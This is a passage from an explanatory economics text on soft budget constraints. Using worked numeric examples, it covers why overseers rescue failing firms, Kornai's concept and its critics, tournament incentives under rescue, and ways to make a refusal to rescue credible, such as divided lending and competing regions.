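| Rescue | Rescues them | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Rescue | Closes them | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.08 |
| Closure | None apply | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

The best result occurs when managers expect closure and do not apply. But if they have already applied, closing their projects gives the worst result, because each poor project loses the first unit of capital and saves almost nothing. (Each closure loses 1 of capital and 0.2 for the manager, and recovers 0.2 from the machines.) If the overseer decides to be tough without convincing managers beforehand, the result falls from 0.32 to 0.08, and the size of that drop measures the temptation to rescue the projects.

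Good projects can suffer too. The overseer cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start, so when it expects to rescue the poor ones, it has to decide whether funding them all is worthwhile. With these values, funding them all breaks even when a third of the projects are good. If fewer are good, an overseer that could not resist rescue would do better to fund none, and the good projects would never start.

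If rescue ended and managers knew it, each poor project that no longer started would save 1.1 in money, the two units of capital less the return of 0.9. The manager would lose the 0.3 she would have gained, and workers and suppliers would lose 0.4. Total welfare would rise by 0.4 per project, but ending rescue would not be a Pareto improvement unless somebody compensated the manager, workers and suppliers, so a wasteful arrangement can still be Pareto-efficient.

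### Sunk cost and the reach of concern

The problem arises because a project must be worth more to justify starting it than to justify finishing it. In the workshop example, closure is worth 0, so the overseer will close a poor project if its total benefits are below 1. A poor project with benefits above 2 was worth funding from the start. If the benefits are between 1 and 2, the overseer should refuse the project at the start but will rescue it later. The overseer gets into this difficulty because it ignores sunk costs, as people are usually advised to do.

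The size of the gap depends on how much of the first unit the overseer can get back. If the workshop's machines were ordinary and sold for 0.9, closure would be worth 0.7 and the caring overseer would close the workshop. If the machines are built into the floor and suit only one kind of table, the overseer will probably rescue it. To predict a rescue, an observer should therefore find out what a competitor's assets would sell for elsewhere, as well as how much sympathy its managers attract.

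Wider concern also adds to the benefits of rescue. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that replacing a profit-seeking central funder with one that maximises social surplus strengthens their conclusion about centralised finance. The overseer in the example does not have to be very caring to rescue the workshop. Suppose it gives full weight to money and a smaller weight *w* to the manager and everyone else. It rescues if −0.1 + 0.7*w* is more than 0.2 − 0.2*w*, that is, when *w* is above one third, and closes the workshop when *w* is lower. This cutoff is much like the threshold of altruism in the Samaritan's game.

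Making failure more painful for the manager gives her more to fear, but it also makes a caring overseer less willing to let her fail, which limits how much it helps. Suppose her loss from closure is 0.6 instead of 0.2. She will now apply only if she thinks the chance of rescue is above about 67 per cent. But the overseer counts her pain too, so closure is now worth −0.4 to it, and the advantage of rescue grows from 0.6 to 1.0. This is an inference from the formula, and it would not apply to an overseer that gave no weight to the manager's feelings.

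At the other extreme, the manager may gain even from a project that the overseer abandons, perhaps because a year in charge looks good on her record. She will then apply in any case, and Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the threat of termination deters nobody. If completing a poor project would still leave her worse off, she won't apply even if rescue is certain. Expected rescue therefore changes who applies only when the manager gains from completion and loses from closure.

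Wider concern can also count against rescue. If a dye works returned 1.3 in its second year and gave its manager 0.3, but did 0.7 of damage to the people downstream, a money lender would keep it going and a caring overseer would close it (assuming the same values on closure as for the workshop). Competition also produces such harms, because a rescued firm keeps customers, workers and materials that its rivals could have used. An overseer that cares about everyone would subtract the rivals' losses from the external effect. But workers at a closing factory can protest, whereas the people a rival would have hired don't know who they are. So an overseer may well overestimate the value of rescue, though none of these models includes that error.

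### Is paternalism to blame?

Kornai, Maskin and Roland say that paternalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a soft budget constraint. It is not necessary because a bank may rescue a project for money alone, as it did with the project that returned 1.4. It is not sufficient because even a caring overseer will close some projects. Suppose the values on closure are the same as before, and a workshop's second year would return 0.5, give the manager 0.3 and give everyone else 0.1. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 that rescue costs, so the overseer closes the workshop. If managers can see these values, they know the workshop would be closed and do not apply.

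Maskin considers an explanation close to paternalism, that socialist states propped up failing firms because they believed in full employment and equality. He does not deny it, but he quotes Marx's opinion that ideology only reflects the underlying economic structure, and so prefers an explanation based on economic differences alone. His preference is about what makes a good explanation and gives no evidence that the beliefs were unimportant.

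A manager's power to block closure can lead to a rescue, just as an overseer's compassion can. Maskin describes a 1992 model by David Li in which the bank and the manager own the capital jointly, and refinancing goes ahead if either of them wants it. If the lender that counts only money owned the furniture workshop jointly with its manager, the lender would gain 0.3 by closing it, but the manager would lose 0.5. The lender would have to pay her at least 0.5 to agree, which is more than it would gain, so the workshop would stay open. Li considered this kind of joint ownership typical of socialism. A forecast of rescue therefore has to consider who can veto a closure as well as what the overseer wants.

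A competitor can also deliberately put itself in a position where the overseer will rescue it. Maskin summarises a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist can cut its costs by making a free investment. In an example with invented figures, it would earn a profit of 1 if it invested and lose 2 if it didn't. Society would still gain 8 from its output without the investment, so a government that cares about society would pay to keep production going. If the two sides bargain and the monopolist gets half of the 8, it ends up with 4 − 2 = 2. That is more than the 1 it would earn by investing, so it deliberately doesn't invest.

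The trick works because nobody else makes the product. In Segal's model, the government pays no subsidy if enough other firms have invested. When there are many firms, one that deliberately stays inefficient has only a small chance of being needed, so it does better to invest and take the certain profit. In managed competition, rivals can therefore harden a budget constraint by making each competitor easier to replace. But Maskin notes that supporting many more firms than the market needs is itself wasteful. By inference, the protection also fails if most competitors get into trouble together, because the overseer then has to rescue some of them.

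### Why overseers rescue

Kornai, Maskin and Roland collected the motives for rescue found in the research. All of these motives belong in the comparison, even though some are irrelevant to a calculation of welfare.

| Motive for rescue | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Recovering part of an earlier loan or investment | The return, compared with the resale value |
| Paternalism towards an organisation that the overseer created or controls | Extra weight on the manager's benefit, or on survival itself |
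| Protecting workers, suppliers, customers and other lenders | The external effect |
| Winning votes or preventing unrest | A benefit to the officials who decide |
| Avoiding blame for having approved a bad project | A benefit to the officials who decide |
| Returning a bribe or a favour | A benefit to the officials who decide |

Officials can benefit personally from a rescue, and this can lead them to rescue a workshop even when doing so lowers welfare. The workshop with benefits of 0.9 should close, because rescuing it would yield net welfare of −0.1, compared with 0 from closing it. But if closure would cause the official who approved it embarrassment worth 0.2 to him, he will rescue it anyway. An observer who put only honest estimates of welfare into the formula would wrongly predict closure.

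It also matters which motive is strongest, because different changes would weaken each one. A lender hoping to recover its money will stop rescuing the firm if the resale value of the firm's assets rises. An overseer worried about families without wages has less reason to rescue if the workers have unemployment insurance. Neither change would do much to deter an official who wants to save the firm because a friend is on its board.

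### Politicians who buy employment

Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained subsidies differently. In their model, a politician wants a firm to employ more people than it needs. If the firm's manager is in charge, the politician pays him to do it. Maskin points out that everything in this model happens at once, so the question of commitment does not arise.

The outcome depends on who owns the profits and who makes the decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping surplus workers would cut a firm's profit by 10 and that their jobs are worth 12 to the politician. Suppose also that each unit he pays the manager costs him 2, because he has to raise taxes or get round the laws against bribery.

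If the state owns all the profit and also controls the firm, the politician orders it to keep the surplus workers and pays nobody. On Maskin's reading there is no soft budget constraint in this case, although the firm is inefficient. In a half-reformed economy, the state might own 90 per cent of the profit while the manager makes the decisions. The manager's share of the loss from keeping the workers is then 1. Paying him that much costs the politician 2, and the state's share of the lost profit is 9, so the politician gains 12 − 9 − 2 = 1 and makes the payment. If the manager owns 90 per cent instead, he will want 9, which costs the politician 18, and the state's share of the lost profit is 1. The politician would lose 7 (12 − 1 − 18 = −7), so he doesn't pay and the firm lets the surplus workers go.

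The result depends on payments being expensive for the politician. If each unit cost him only 1, he would gain 2 under either division of ownership and would buy the jobs in both cases. Privatisation works in this model by making interference more expensive for the politician, who still wants the jobs as much as before.

Both accounts predict public money for firms with too many workers, but they differ on the overseer's attitude to it. An overseer with a commitment problem regrets the policy as a whole and would welcome a device that stopped it from rescuing, because it would then reach 0.48 instead of 0.32. A politician who buys jobs gets what he wants from the policy, so he would resist such a device or find a way round it. This contrast is an inference from the models, but an observer could use it. If a government repeatedly declines chances to commit itself to not rescuing firms, the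 purchase of employment becomes the more likely explanation. The job protection that Anderson and his co-authors suspected in Mongolia fits either account, since the government could have been buying jobs, or the threat to jobs could have made it unable to refuse a rescue.

Maskin adds that buying jobs may be good policy. If the politician's wishes match the public's real interests, government control would give a better result than leaving the firm to maximise profit. The payment would be like a city paying for a night bus. To call the arrangement a failure, one needs a reason to think the jobs are worth less to the public than to the politician.

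### Whether the models describe Kornai's idea

Mehrdad Vahabi (2001) makes the most thorough objection to this modelling in *The Soft Budget Constraint: A Theoretical Clarification*. He argues that the economists who formalised Kornai's concept replaced it with a different one. Kornai treated the budget constraint as an empirical fact, but Vahabi says the newer models treat it as something rational agents choose. The overseer works out whether rescue pays, the manager works out what the overseer will do, and softness results from their two calculations. Vahabi considers this "irreconcilable" with Kornai's conception.

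Part of the disagreement is about how managers behave. Kornai described managers who try to keep their firms alive, and in 1983 he and Jörgen Weibull modelled them using Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, or settling for a result that is good enough. The managers in the formal models maximise, so they apply for funds when the chance of rescue passes 40 per cent. Kornai's managers have learned over years that firms do not close, and might keep acting on that long after the chance of rescue has fallen.

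Kornai attributed soft budget constraints to the political and social surroundings in which the state acts, while in the models they arise from the overseer's own interest in the outcome. The models also treat the relation between overseer and firm as a contract, and Vahabi objects that this leaves out formal authority, the power of a superior over a subordinate. His criticism seems fair for models of a bank and a borrower. It is weaker for the welfare-maximising version, in which the overseer can at least have a parent's concerns, although the manager still cannot lobby, disobey or receive orders.

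Vahabi also criticises Kornai. Kornai describes soft budget constraints as habits that institutions produce, but he identifies hard ones with a competitive market in equilibrium, where firms maximise profit and all markets balance. He then uses this ideal to measure how wasteful the soft ones are. Vahabi regards this as a contradiction, since firms can live within their means even in an economy far from equilibrium, such as one with high unemployment. He concludes that the formal models developed one half of Kornai's thinking and dropped the other. Kornai evidently found the two halves compatible enough to write a joint review with Maskin and Roland two years later.

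Maskin and Kornai also define soft budget constraints differently. For Maskin, one exists whenever an enterprise can extract more money ex post than would have been efficient ex ante. Kornai requires a recurrent practice that managers come to expect. The manager in the formal model also expects rescue, and acts on that expectation before any rescue has taken place, but she expects it because she has analysed the overseer's incentives, whereas Kornai's manager expects it because it keeps happening. Neither definition covers help that arrives before any loss. Vahabi credits the economist Szabó with pointing out that subsidies, tax reliefs and cheap loans granted at the start of the year can soften a budget constraint too.

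The Hungarian evidence does not settle which reading is better. The harder constraints on state farms fit Kornai's emphasis on surroundings. But a formal theorist could answer that the cooperatives and private plots around the farms would have taken over a failed farm's land and workers, so closing it would have done less harm and the overseer had less reason to rescue it.

Firms that lost money every year are harder to explain with Dewatripont and Maskin's model. In that model, one more payment finishes the project. No single payment is enough for a firm that needs money every year, so an overseer that looked ahead would compare closing the firm with making the whole series of future payments. It would keep paying only if the firm's survival was worth that much, or if it believed each time that this payment would be the last. Schaffer's model explains such firms more easily, because every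 year the manager can neglect the work and the centre can pay to save the output. Kornai's account explains them more easily still, because a state that always rescues firms needs no new reason each time.

An observer would need a case where rescue has clearly stopped being in the overseer's interest, but the surrounding institutions are unchanged, to separate the two readings. The formal models predict that closures will begin there and managers will quickly adjust. On Kornai's reading, rescues could continue for years, and managers could keep acting as if they can count on them.

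Vahabi also doubts that soft budget constraints are always wasteful. The standard results on their inefficiency assume that firms make familiar goods by known methods. He cites a model by Dieter Bös and Christoph Lülfesmann in which a soft budget constraint can be efficient because the firm is developing something new with partly unknown technology. Dewatripont and Maskin similarly conclude that the discipline that keeps out poor slow projects may also deter managers with profitable slow ones. A workshop with total benefits of 2.5 is worth both its units of capital, but after the first year it may look exactly like the one with benefits of 1.6. An overseer that closed every unfinished project would avoid a loss of 0.4 on the poor workshop but give up a gain of 0.5 on the other.

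## Calculating how much rivalry is left when losers are rescued

Most of these models have one manager and one overseer. In managed competition the manager also has rivals, who might supply the pressure that the overseer cannot. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, doubt this, arguing from Dewatripont and Maskin's model that competition for customers will not harden state firms' budget constraints as long as one centre finances them all. But a firm with a soft budget constraint may still try to beat its rivals if winning is worth more than losing and being rescued. A model of workplace contests makes it possible to calculate how hard the firm tries, which depends on the difference between these two payoffs.

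### A contest between two factories

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied workers whose pay depends on rank. Two contestants each produce an amount that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Whoever produces more gets a fixed prize W₁ and the other gets a smaller prize W₂, however close the result. Each chooses an effort beforehand, taking the other's as given. If they have the same costs and care only about their average gain, both settle at the level where

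marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Here g(0) is the probability density of the difference in luck at zero. It measures how fast extra effort raises the chance of winning when the two rivals are level. When luck matters a lot, g(0) is small and the same prizes produce less effort.

Lazear and Rosen's model has no rescues, so this illustration adds them, using invented figures. Two identical furniture factories compete for customers. The director of the winning factory gains 50. Without a rescue, the losing factory closes and its director gets nothing. An effort of *e* costs a director *e*²/2, so her marginal cost is *e*. If g(0) is 0.1, one more unit of effort adds about 10 percentage points to her chance of winning, which is worth 5 to her. Each director therefore puts in 5 units of effort, the level at which marginal cost equals this gain.

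Now suppose the ministry may rescue the loser, and that rescue would be worth 40 to the director. If she puts the chance of rescue at one half, losing is worth 20 to her, so the gap shrinks to 30 and her effort to 3. If she is certain of rescue, the gap is 10 and her effort is 1. The ministry might also make the winner pay for the rescue. With a chance of one half, winning is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 and losing is worth 20, so the gap is 10 and her effort is again 1.

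| Chance of a rescue worth 40 | Who pays for it | Winning | Losing | Effort of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| One half | Outsiders | 50 | 20 | 3 |
| Certain | Outsiders | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| One half | The winner | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Certain | The winner | 10 | 40 | 0 |

If *q* is the chance of rescue, effort is 5 − 4*q* when outsiders pay for the rescue and 5 − 8*q* when the winner pays. When the winner pays, effort falls to zero at a 62.5 per cent chance of rescue, and above that a director would rather lose than win.

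The directors have little reason to object to this arrangement, since it leaves both of them better off while their customers bear the loss. Without rescue, each can expect an average prize of 25 and spends 12.5 on effort. With a 50% chance of a rescue funded by the winner, the average prize is still 25, but each spends only 0.5 on effort.

Promising to rescue one factory also reduces effort at the other, so counting only the slack in the rescued factory understates the damage. Suppose that only the first director is certain of rescue, that outsiders pay for it, and that luck follows the usual bell curve. The first director's effort is then about 0.8. Her rival still has 50 at stake, but is now so far ahead that further effort adds less to her chance of winning, so she cuts her effort from 5 to about 3.8. Their combined effort is about 4.5, compared with 10 when neither expects rescue.

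### Taxing the winner year after year

In Hungary, the state took most of the gains of the best firms and wiped out the losses of the worst. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland link this practice of taxing good performers to save poor ones to the *ratchet effect*. Maskin and Xu credit the model of that effect to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, who in 1985 described a planner that cannot commit to leaving a firm's incentives alone after learning how much the firm can produce.

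Suppose a director could earn an extra 10 this year by running her factory at full capacity. The ministry would then know how much the factory can produce, and would raise its tax by 4 a year for the next three years to pay for rescues elsewhere. She would gain 10 and lose 12, so she holds production back. The ministry would like to promise not to raise her tax, but the promise is hard to keep because it cannot refuse to rescue failing factories next year and will know that hers can pay more.

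Knowing more about the losers can also do harm. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Faure-Grimaud in which a regulator could save a firm's project by diverting capital to it. This is expensive, and a project whose manager works hard will probably succeed anyway, so the regulator stays out. Then a stock market opens, and the firm's share price accurately predicts whether the project will fail. The regulator can now save its capital for when the project would otherwise fail, and the manager, knowing this, stops making an effort.

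### Competing for the overseer's favour

Kornai observed that managers with soft budget constraints turn their attention from customers to officials. The contest between the factories gives a rough idea of when this becomes worthwhile. With equal efforts, each director has an even chance of losing, so an extra percentage point on her chance of rescue is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to her. An extra point on her chance of winning is worth one per cent of the gap between winning and losing, which is 0.5 when nobody expects rescue, 0.3 when the chance of rescue is 50 per cent, and 0.2 when it is 75 per cent. Above 75 per cent, she gains more from an extra point on her chance of rescue than from one on her chance of winning. How she divides her time between officials and customers will also depend on how hard it is to raise each chance.

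Firms may have to look needy to win the overseer's favour. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Berglof and Roland in which a bank can either close its bad projects or ask the government for money to continue them. The government pays whatever the bank cannot. A bank with few good projects earns little, so the subsidy covers more of the cost and the bank does better by asking for it. The government makes sure that the bank spends the money on the projects, but this does not discourage the bank from asking. In a related model by Wang, state firms with partial autonomy deliberately misallocate their own funds so that the government has to spend more on them.

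Firms can compete fiercely for help, so an observer who sees directors working long hours and watching each other closely should check whether they are trying to impress customers or the overseer.

### Research projects that nobody stops

Nobody can tell in advance which research projects will work, so a funder has to start many and stop most of them. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) examines what happens when the funder cannot bring itself to stop any. Maskin and Xu describe the model date by date.

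1. At date 0 the funder may screen proposals by consulting experts and holding committee meetings. Screening costs money and delays the work by one period.
2. At date 1 the funder pays for research. In the course of it, the innovator learns whether the project will be cheap or expensive to finish, but the funder does not.
3. At date 2 the project needs money for development, and an innovator who knows that it will be expensive can stop.
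4. At date 3 a cheap project is complete and may succeed. An expensive one has earned nothing and needs a further payment.
5. At date 4 an expensive project that received this payment is complete, with the same chance of success as a cheap one.

Suppose research costs 1, development costs 2, an expensive project needs a further 4, and the expected return is 5. These numbers are again invented and ignore the cost of delay. A cheap project gains 2 and an expensive one loses 2. But by date 3 the funder has already spent 3 on the expensive project, and a further 4 will bring in 5, so the funder pays. The innovator benefits personally from finishing, so he carries on at date 2. If he knew that the funder would refuse the further 4, he would stop at date 2, and the project would lose only the 1 spent on research.

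If 40 per cent of the projects in a field are cheap, a funder that can refuse gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 per project. One that cannot refuse makes 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so it should not fund the field unless it can identify the cheap projects in advance. To break even, it would need half the projects to be cheap, whereas a funder that can refuse needs a third.

A funder in this position relies on screening. Qian and Xu find that bureaucratic screening rejects promising projects and delays innovation. In an earlier version, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, they call the underlying problem "too-late-to stop". Screening works better when people already understand the science. Maskin and Xu use this to explain why the Soviet Union did well in aerospace, where the physical principles were clear from the outset, and badly in computers, where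 the science was still at an early stage. The contrast fits the model, but it is a weak test because it covers only two industries and their results were already known.

The model also qualifies the idea that rivalry could still be a means of discovery if losers were treated generously. An overseer that never stops a failing attempt can still observe which attempts work, but it will allow fewer attempts and favour those that experts can judge in advance.

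### Failing together

An overseer that would let one competitor fail may be unable to let all of them fail, which gives competitors a reason to take the same risks. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model this for banks. When few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks therefore herd into the same risks, which makes it more likely that many will fail at once. The "too big to fail" guarantee mainly affects large banks, but in their model small banks have the stronger incentive to herd.

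Suppose two banks can each lend to either the timber trade or the wool trade. Each trade collapses in 10 per cent of years, independently of the other. If the banks choose different trades, each fails alone in 9 per cent of years, and both fail in 1 per cent. If they choose the same trade, both fail in 10 per cent of years and neither ever fails alone. A manager who loses her post only when her bank fails alone can therefore cut that risk from 9 per cent to zero by copying her rival, but the regulator then faces a double failure ten times as often.

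In the 2004 version of the paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest letting surviving banks buy failed ones at a discount, and partly nationalising the banks that the regulator rescues. Suppose a manager loses 10 if she loses her bank, gains 4 if she buys the failed rival cheaply, and loses 7 if her bank is partly nationalised. Her expected annual loss is now 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 7 − 0.09 × 4 = 0.61 if she chooses a different trade from her rival, and 0.10 × 7 = 0.70 if she copies her rival's. She therefore chooses the different trade, even though the regulator still rescues both banks whenever both fail.

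Firms can fail together even if they did not choose the same market. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Perotti in which a government tightens bank credit to harden budget constraints and force firms to restructure. Firms that have not restructured run short of cash and sell on credit to customers who may never pay. Managers expect that the government will not allow mass insolvency, so once enough firms are close to insolvency, even those that could reform gamble on a general rescue instead. Tightening credit therefore reduces restructuring.

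The same problem can arise when an overseer helps everyone at once. Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, summarises a 2012 model by Farhi and Tirole in which a central bank responds to trouble with low interest rates, which it cannot aim precisely at the banks that need them. The model has more than one equilibrium, or self-sustaining pattern of behaviour. A bank that gambles while most others are cautious may fail without any general rescue, but if most banks gamble, the central bank will have to respond, which makes caution less profitable. Farhi and Tirole find that a cap on short-term debt leaves only the outcome that a central bank able to commit itself would have reached.

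In Zaretski's own model, by contrast, promised transfers to banks make crises rarer. A banker can run off with part of the bank's assets, but is less tempted to if the bank will be worth more in future. Zaretski argues that such transfers do not encourage recklessness because they go to the whole system. But they favour surviving banks over new ones, which raises the value of surviving. This makes them closer to a prize in the factory contest than to a rescue, so the result gives little support to rescuing failed banks.

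### What still rewards effort

Some discipline remains even when losers are rescued. Even when a director was certain to be rescued if she lost, and outsiders paid for the rescue, she put in 1, because winning was still worth 10 more than losing. Large companies often run contests of this kind. Lazear and Rosen point out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills cannot have tripled overnight. They explain the higher salary as a prize that makes everyone in the junior positions work harder. Vice-presidents who miss the promotion usually keep their jobs and salaries, but they still had a reason to compete for it.

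Loss of rank is especially hard for a rescuer to offset, because the ministry can replace a loser's income but cannot make both factories first. If coming first is worth 20 to a director for its own sake, she will put in 2 even if the ministry equalises the two directors' incomes.

Reputation is more fragile because it depends on others seeing who did well. In a model by Huang and Xu that Maskin and Xu describe, a single funder keeps bad projects going, so lenders cannot distinguish the banks with good projects from the rest. They treat every bank as average, so a good bank pays more to borrow. Hungary's official accounts similarly hid most losses. An overseer that wants reputation to motivate competitors should therefore publish their results both before and after counting any help.

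Firms' ranking can stay informative even in a slump. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* finds that, for contestants who dislike risk, rewarding rank works better than rewarding each one's output separately if large shocks hit everyone alike, but worse if there are no such shocks. An overseer that has to rescue a whole industry could still reward the firms that did least badly. But this would not stop firms from herding, because a disaster that hits them all equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

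Lazear and Rosen show that effort is efficient when its marginal cost equals the value of what it produces. If customers value each unit of output at 5, the efficient effort is 5, and each factory yields 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 after the cost of effort. An expected rescue worth 10 lowers effort to 4 and the yield to 12, a loss of 4 per cent. The loss rises to 16 per cent if the expected rescue is worth 20, and to 64 per cent if it is worth 40. Because the loss grows with the square of the missing effort, it is small for a modest rescue but very large for a nearly complete one.

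Rescuing losers can even improve the result if the stakes start too high. With a gap of 80, each director would put in 8, and the factory would yield only 40 − 32 = 8. A guaranteed rescue worth 30 would cut the gap to 50 and bring effort back to 5. So prizes, rank and reputation motivate enough effort when the gap left after rescue is about as large as the work justifies, effort visibly affects who wins, and the overseer does not later take the winnings away.

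### Why prizes do not remove bad performers

An overseer with plenty of money could restore effort without refusing to rescue anyone. If the loser is certain of 40, a prize of 90 brings the gap back to 50 and effort back to 5. The two rewards then cost 130 instead of 50. The gap determines effort, but Lazear and Rosen show that the level of the prizes determines who enters. A director with no hope of winning now gets 40 for taking part instead of nothing. They find a similar difficulty among workers of unequal ability, since the less able try to join firms meant for the more able.

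In the basic contest, the loser is as capable as the winner and merely unlucky, so keeping her factory open does not lower the quality of what remains. But Lazear and Rosen note that if the "luck" is really a lasting difference, such as a better manager, the result helps predict future performance. If that difference follows the bell curve used earlier, the winner will on average produce about 1.6 units more than an untried newcomer making the same effort, and the loser about 1.6 less. An overseer that keeps the loser instead of replacing her with a newcomer gives up those 1.6 units every year, however well the prize motivates her.

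A competitor known to be weak also makes its rivals try less hard. Suppose one factory has methods that give it a 5-unit advantage, and nobody expects rescue. The prize gap is still 50, but both directors know who will probably win, so each puts in only about 2.3 units of effort. The factories produce about 7.3 and 2.3. Lazear and Rosen show that handicaps can let everyone compete efficiently when ability is known in advance. If the ministry credits the weaker factory with 5 units when it judges the contest, both directors put in 5 again, and the factories produce 10 and 5. Replacing the weaker factory with one as good as its rival would give 10 and 10.

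The overseer also needs a new project to replace the failing one. In another model by Berglof and Roland, which Maskin and Xu summarise, a bank pays for new projects with the returns from its first ones. If it keeps bad projects going, it has earned less and spends part of that money on the bad projects. New projects then go unfunded, including any that would have done better than the bad ones.

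## Making a refusal to rescue credible

Suppose the ministry announces that it will close any furniture workshop that fails. In the earlier example, rescuing a poor workshop was worth 0.6 to a caring overseer and closing it was worth 0. The announcement changes neither value, so a manager who can work them out will still expect a rescue. The Hungarian government's warnings in the late 1970s had this weakness.

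To make a refusal believable, the overseer has to change something that will still hold after the loss, such as who has the money, what else the money could be used for, or who decides whether to rescue. Economists have worked out several ways to do this, but all have drawbacks, and most depend on conditions that an overseer cannot create by decree.

### Several lenders with different information

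Dewatripont and Maskin's proposal to divide credit among several lenders works by weakening the supervision of poor projects. A completed poor project earns either a fixed sum or nothing. The bank that made the first loan can raise the chance of success by supervising it closely, but supervision is costly and no other bank can see how much the first bank does.

In an invented example, a project returns 3 if it succeeds, and raising its chance of success to *a* costs 2*a*² in supervision. A bank that owns all the capital supervises until the chance is 0.75, because more supervision would cost more than it earns. The expected return is then 2.25, or 1.125 after the cost of supervision. That is more than the 1 a second loan costs, so the bank makes the loan.

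Now suppose the original bank has only one unit of capital, so the manager has to get the second unit from a new bank. If the new bank believes the chance of success is 0.75, it will ask for 1.33 out of the 3 to break even on average. But the original bank then keeps only 1.67 from a success, and supervises only enough to make the chance 0.42. The new bank foresees this and asks for 2.40, which leaves the original bank 0.60 and cuts the chance to 0.15. At that chance the new bank would need 6.67, more than the project can ever earn. It therefore refuses to lend, and managers who know that their projects are poor do not apply.

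Let Π\* be the expected return, after the cost of supervision, when one bank owns all the capital, and Π\*\* the same return when a new bank has to put in the second unit. Dividing the capital hardens the budget constraint if

Π\* > 1 > Π\*\*.

In the example, Π\* is 1.125 and Π\*\* is 0 because supervision collapses. Two banks would finish the project, just as one would, if both values were above 1, and even a single bank would refuse if both were below 1.

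Dewatripont and Maskin also let investors form either large banks or small ones. When the inequality holds, only small banks survive. A large bank attracts managers with poor projects and has to charge good managers more to cover the losses, so a small bank can offer the good managers better terms. Competition among lenders therefore keeps the capital divided without anyone enforcing it. A state can undo this because it can print money to refinance a project, and Dewatripont and Maskin call such a centre "too liquid". By inference, an overseer that lends to the new bank whenever it hesitates has not divided the capital.

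Having several lenders can also prevent a rescue by delaying it. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Povel in which two banks have jointly financed a project and must agree on how to continue it. Their bargaining may take so long that continuing is no longer worthwhile.

In another model, by Huang and Xu, two funders hold different pieces of information. One might know about a workshop's machines and the other about its customers. There are two plans for finishing the workshop, and it takes both pieces of information to identify the right one, which would return 1.4, while the wrong one would return 0.4. But the more strongly a funder's own information favours a plan, the more that funder stands to gain from the other plan, so neither will report honestly. Huang and Xu show that no procedure can both get the funders to report honestly and use their reports to choose the right plan. Finishing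 the workshop costs 1, and choosing a plan by coin toss would return only 0.9 on average, so the funders stop, whereas a single funder who knew both things would have carried on.

Funders can arrange this deliberately by making sure they learn different things. The model predicts that they will do so for risky research, as venture capital investors often do, and that a single funder will suit safer projects.

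### South Korea and Taiwan in 1997

Huang and Xu applied the same reasoning to the 1997 East Asian financial crisis. In their model, banks lend to one another when depositors withdraw more than expected. When several banks finance each project, they stop the bad ones, and everyone can see which have stopped, so a bank with good projects can borrow easily. When a single bank or the government coordinates finance, bad projects continue, so even a good bank pays too much to borrow, and a large withdrawal can ruin it. Depositors who foresee this withdraw early, and the panic can bring down the market for loans between banks.

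Huang and Xu compared South Korea with Taiwan. The Korean government had long steered bank credit to large conglomerates, while Taiwanese firms relied more on separate sources of finance. At the end of 1997 Korea needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund, but Taiwan came through the crisis without a collapse. The model predicts this contrast. However, Taiwan also had large foreign currency reserves and little foreign debt, which would have protected it even if its firms' budget constraints had been soft. Comparing two economies cannot separate these explanations.

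### Regions that compete for investment

Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland (1998) proposed dividing the overseer instead of the lenders. In their model, which Maskin and Xu summarise, a government can spend its revenue on rescuing state firms or on infrastructure such as roads. A manager would rather not reorganise her firm, so she does it only if the firm would otherwise go bankrupt.

Suppose each unit spent on rescuing a failing firm is worth 1.4, and the next unit spent on roads is worth 1.2 to the country. A central government would rescue the firm. But if regional governments collect and spend the taxes, a new road also draws investors away from the neighbouring region. If that is worth a further 0.5 to the region that builds the road, the road is worth 1.7 to its government, which would build it and let the firm fail. The manager can predict this, so she reorganises the firm and it survives.

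The regional government in this example cares about its own people as much as the central government does, and refuses to rescue the firm only because it has a better use for the money. For this to hold, investors must be able to move between regions. The region must also be short of money, since a government that could borrow freely would both build the road and rescue the firm.

Maskin and Xu report an argument that China benefited from such an arrangement. It had given local governments financial authority even before the reforms of the late 1970s, and they had too little money to bail out loss-making firms. The Mongolian survey is consistent with this argument, because managers expected much less help from local owners than from the central government. But the surplus labour that Dong and Putterman measured in Chinese state firms rose during these years, so devolution can't have hardened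 every budget constraint.

### Governments that refused, and governments that paid

A region can have a soft budget constraint too, if the government above it will pay its debts. Between 1841 and 1843, eight American states and the territory of Florida stopped paying interest on debts taken on mostly for canals, railways and banks. In 1790 the federal government had taken over the states' debts from the War of Independence, so there was a precedent for a rescue, but this time Congress refused. Some states later resumed payment and others repudiated part of what they owed. Many then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

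In 1992, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that two federal states, Bremen and Saarland, were in a budgetary emergency and that the rest of the federation had a duty to help them. Federal payments to the two states ran from 1994 to 2004, yet Bremen had more debt at the end than at the beginning. The state of Berlin later asked for similar help, and the court turned it down in 2006.

Several things probably made it easier for Congress to refuse. American states set their own taxes, so a state in default could recover by raising them, whereas a German *Land* controls few of its tax rates. Foreigners held much of the American debt and could not vote. States that had borrowed little did not want to pay for the others, and no court ordered Congress to do so. The refusal still hurt the federal government's own credit, and European lenders turned it away in 1842.

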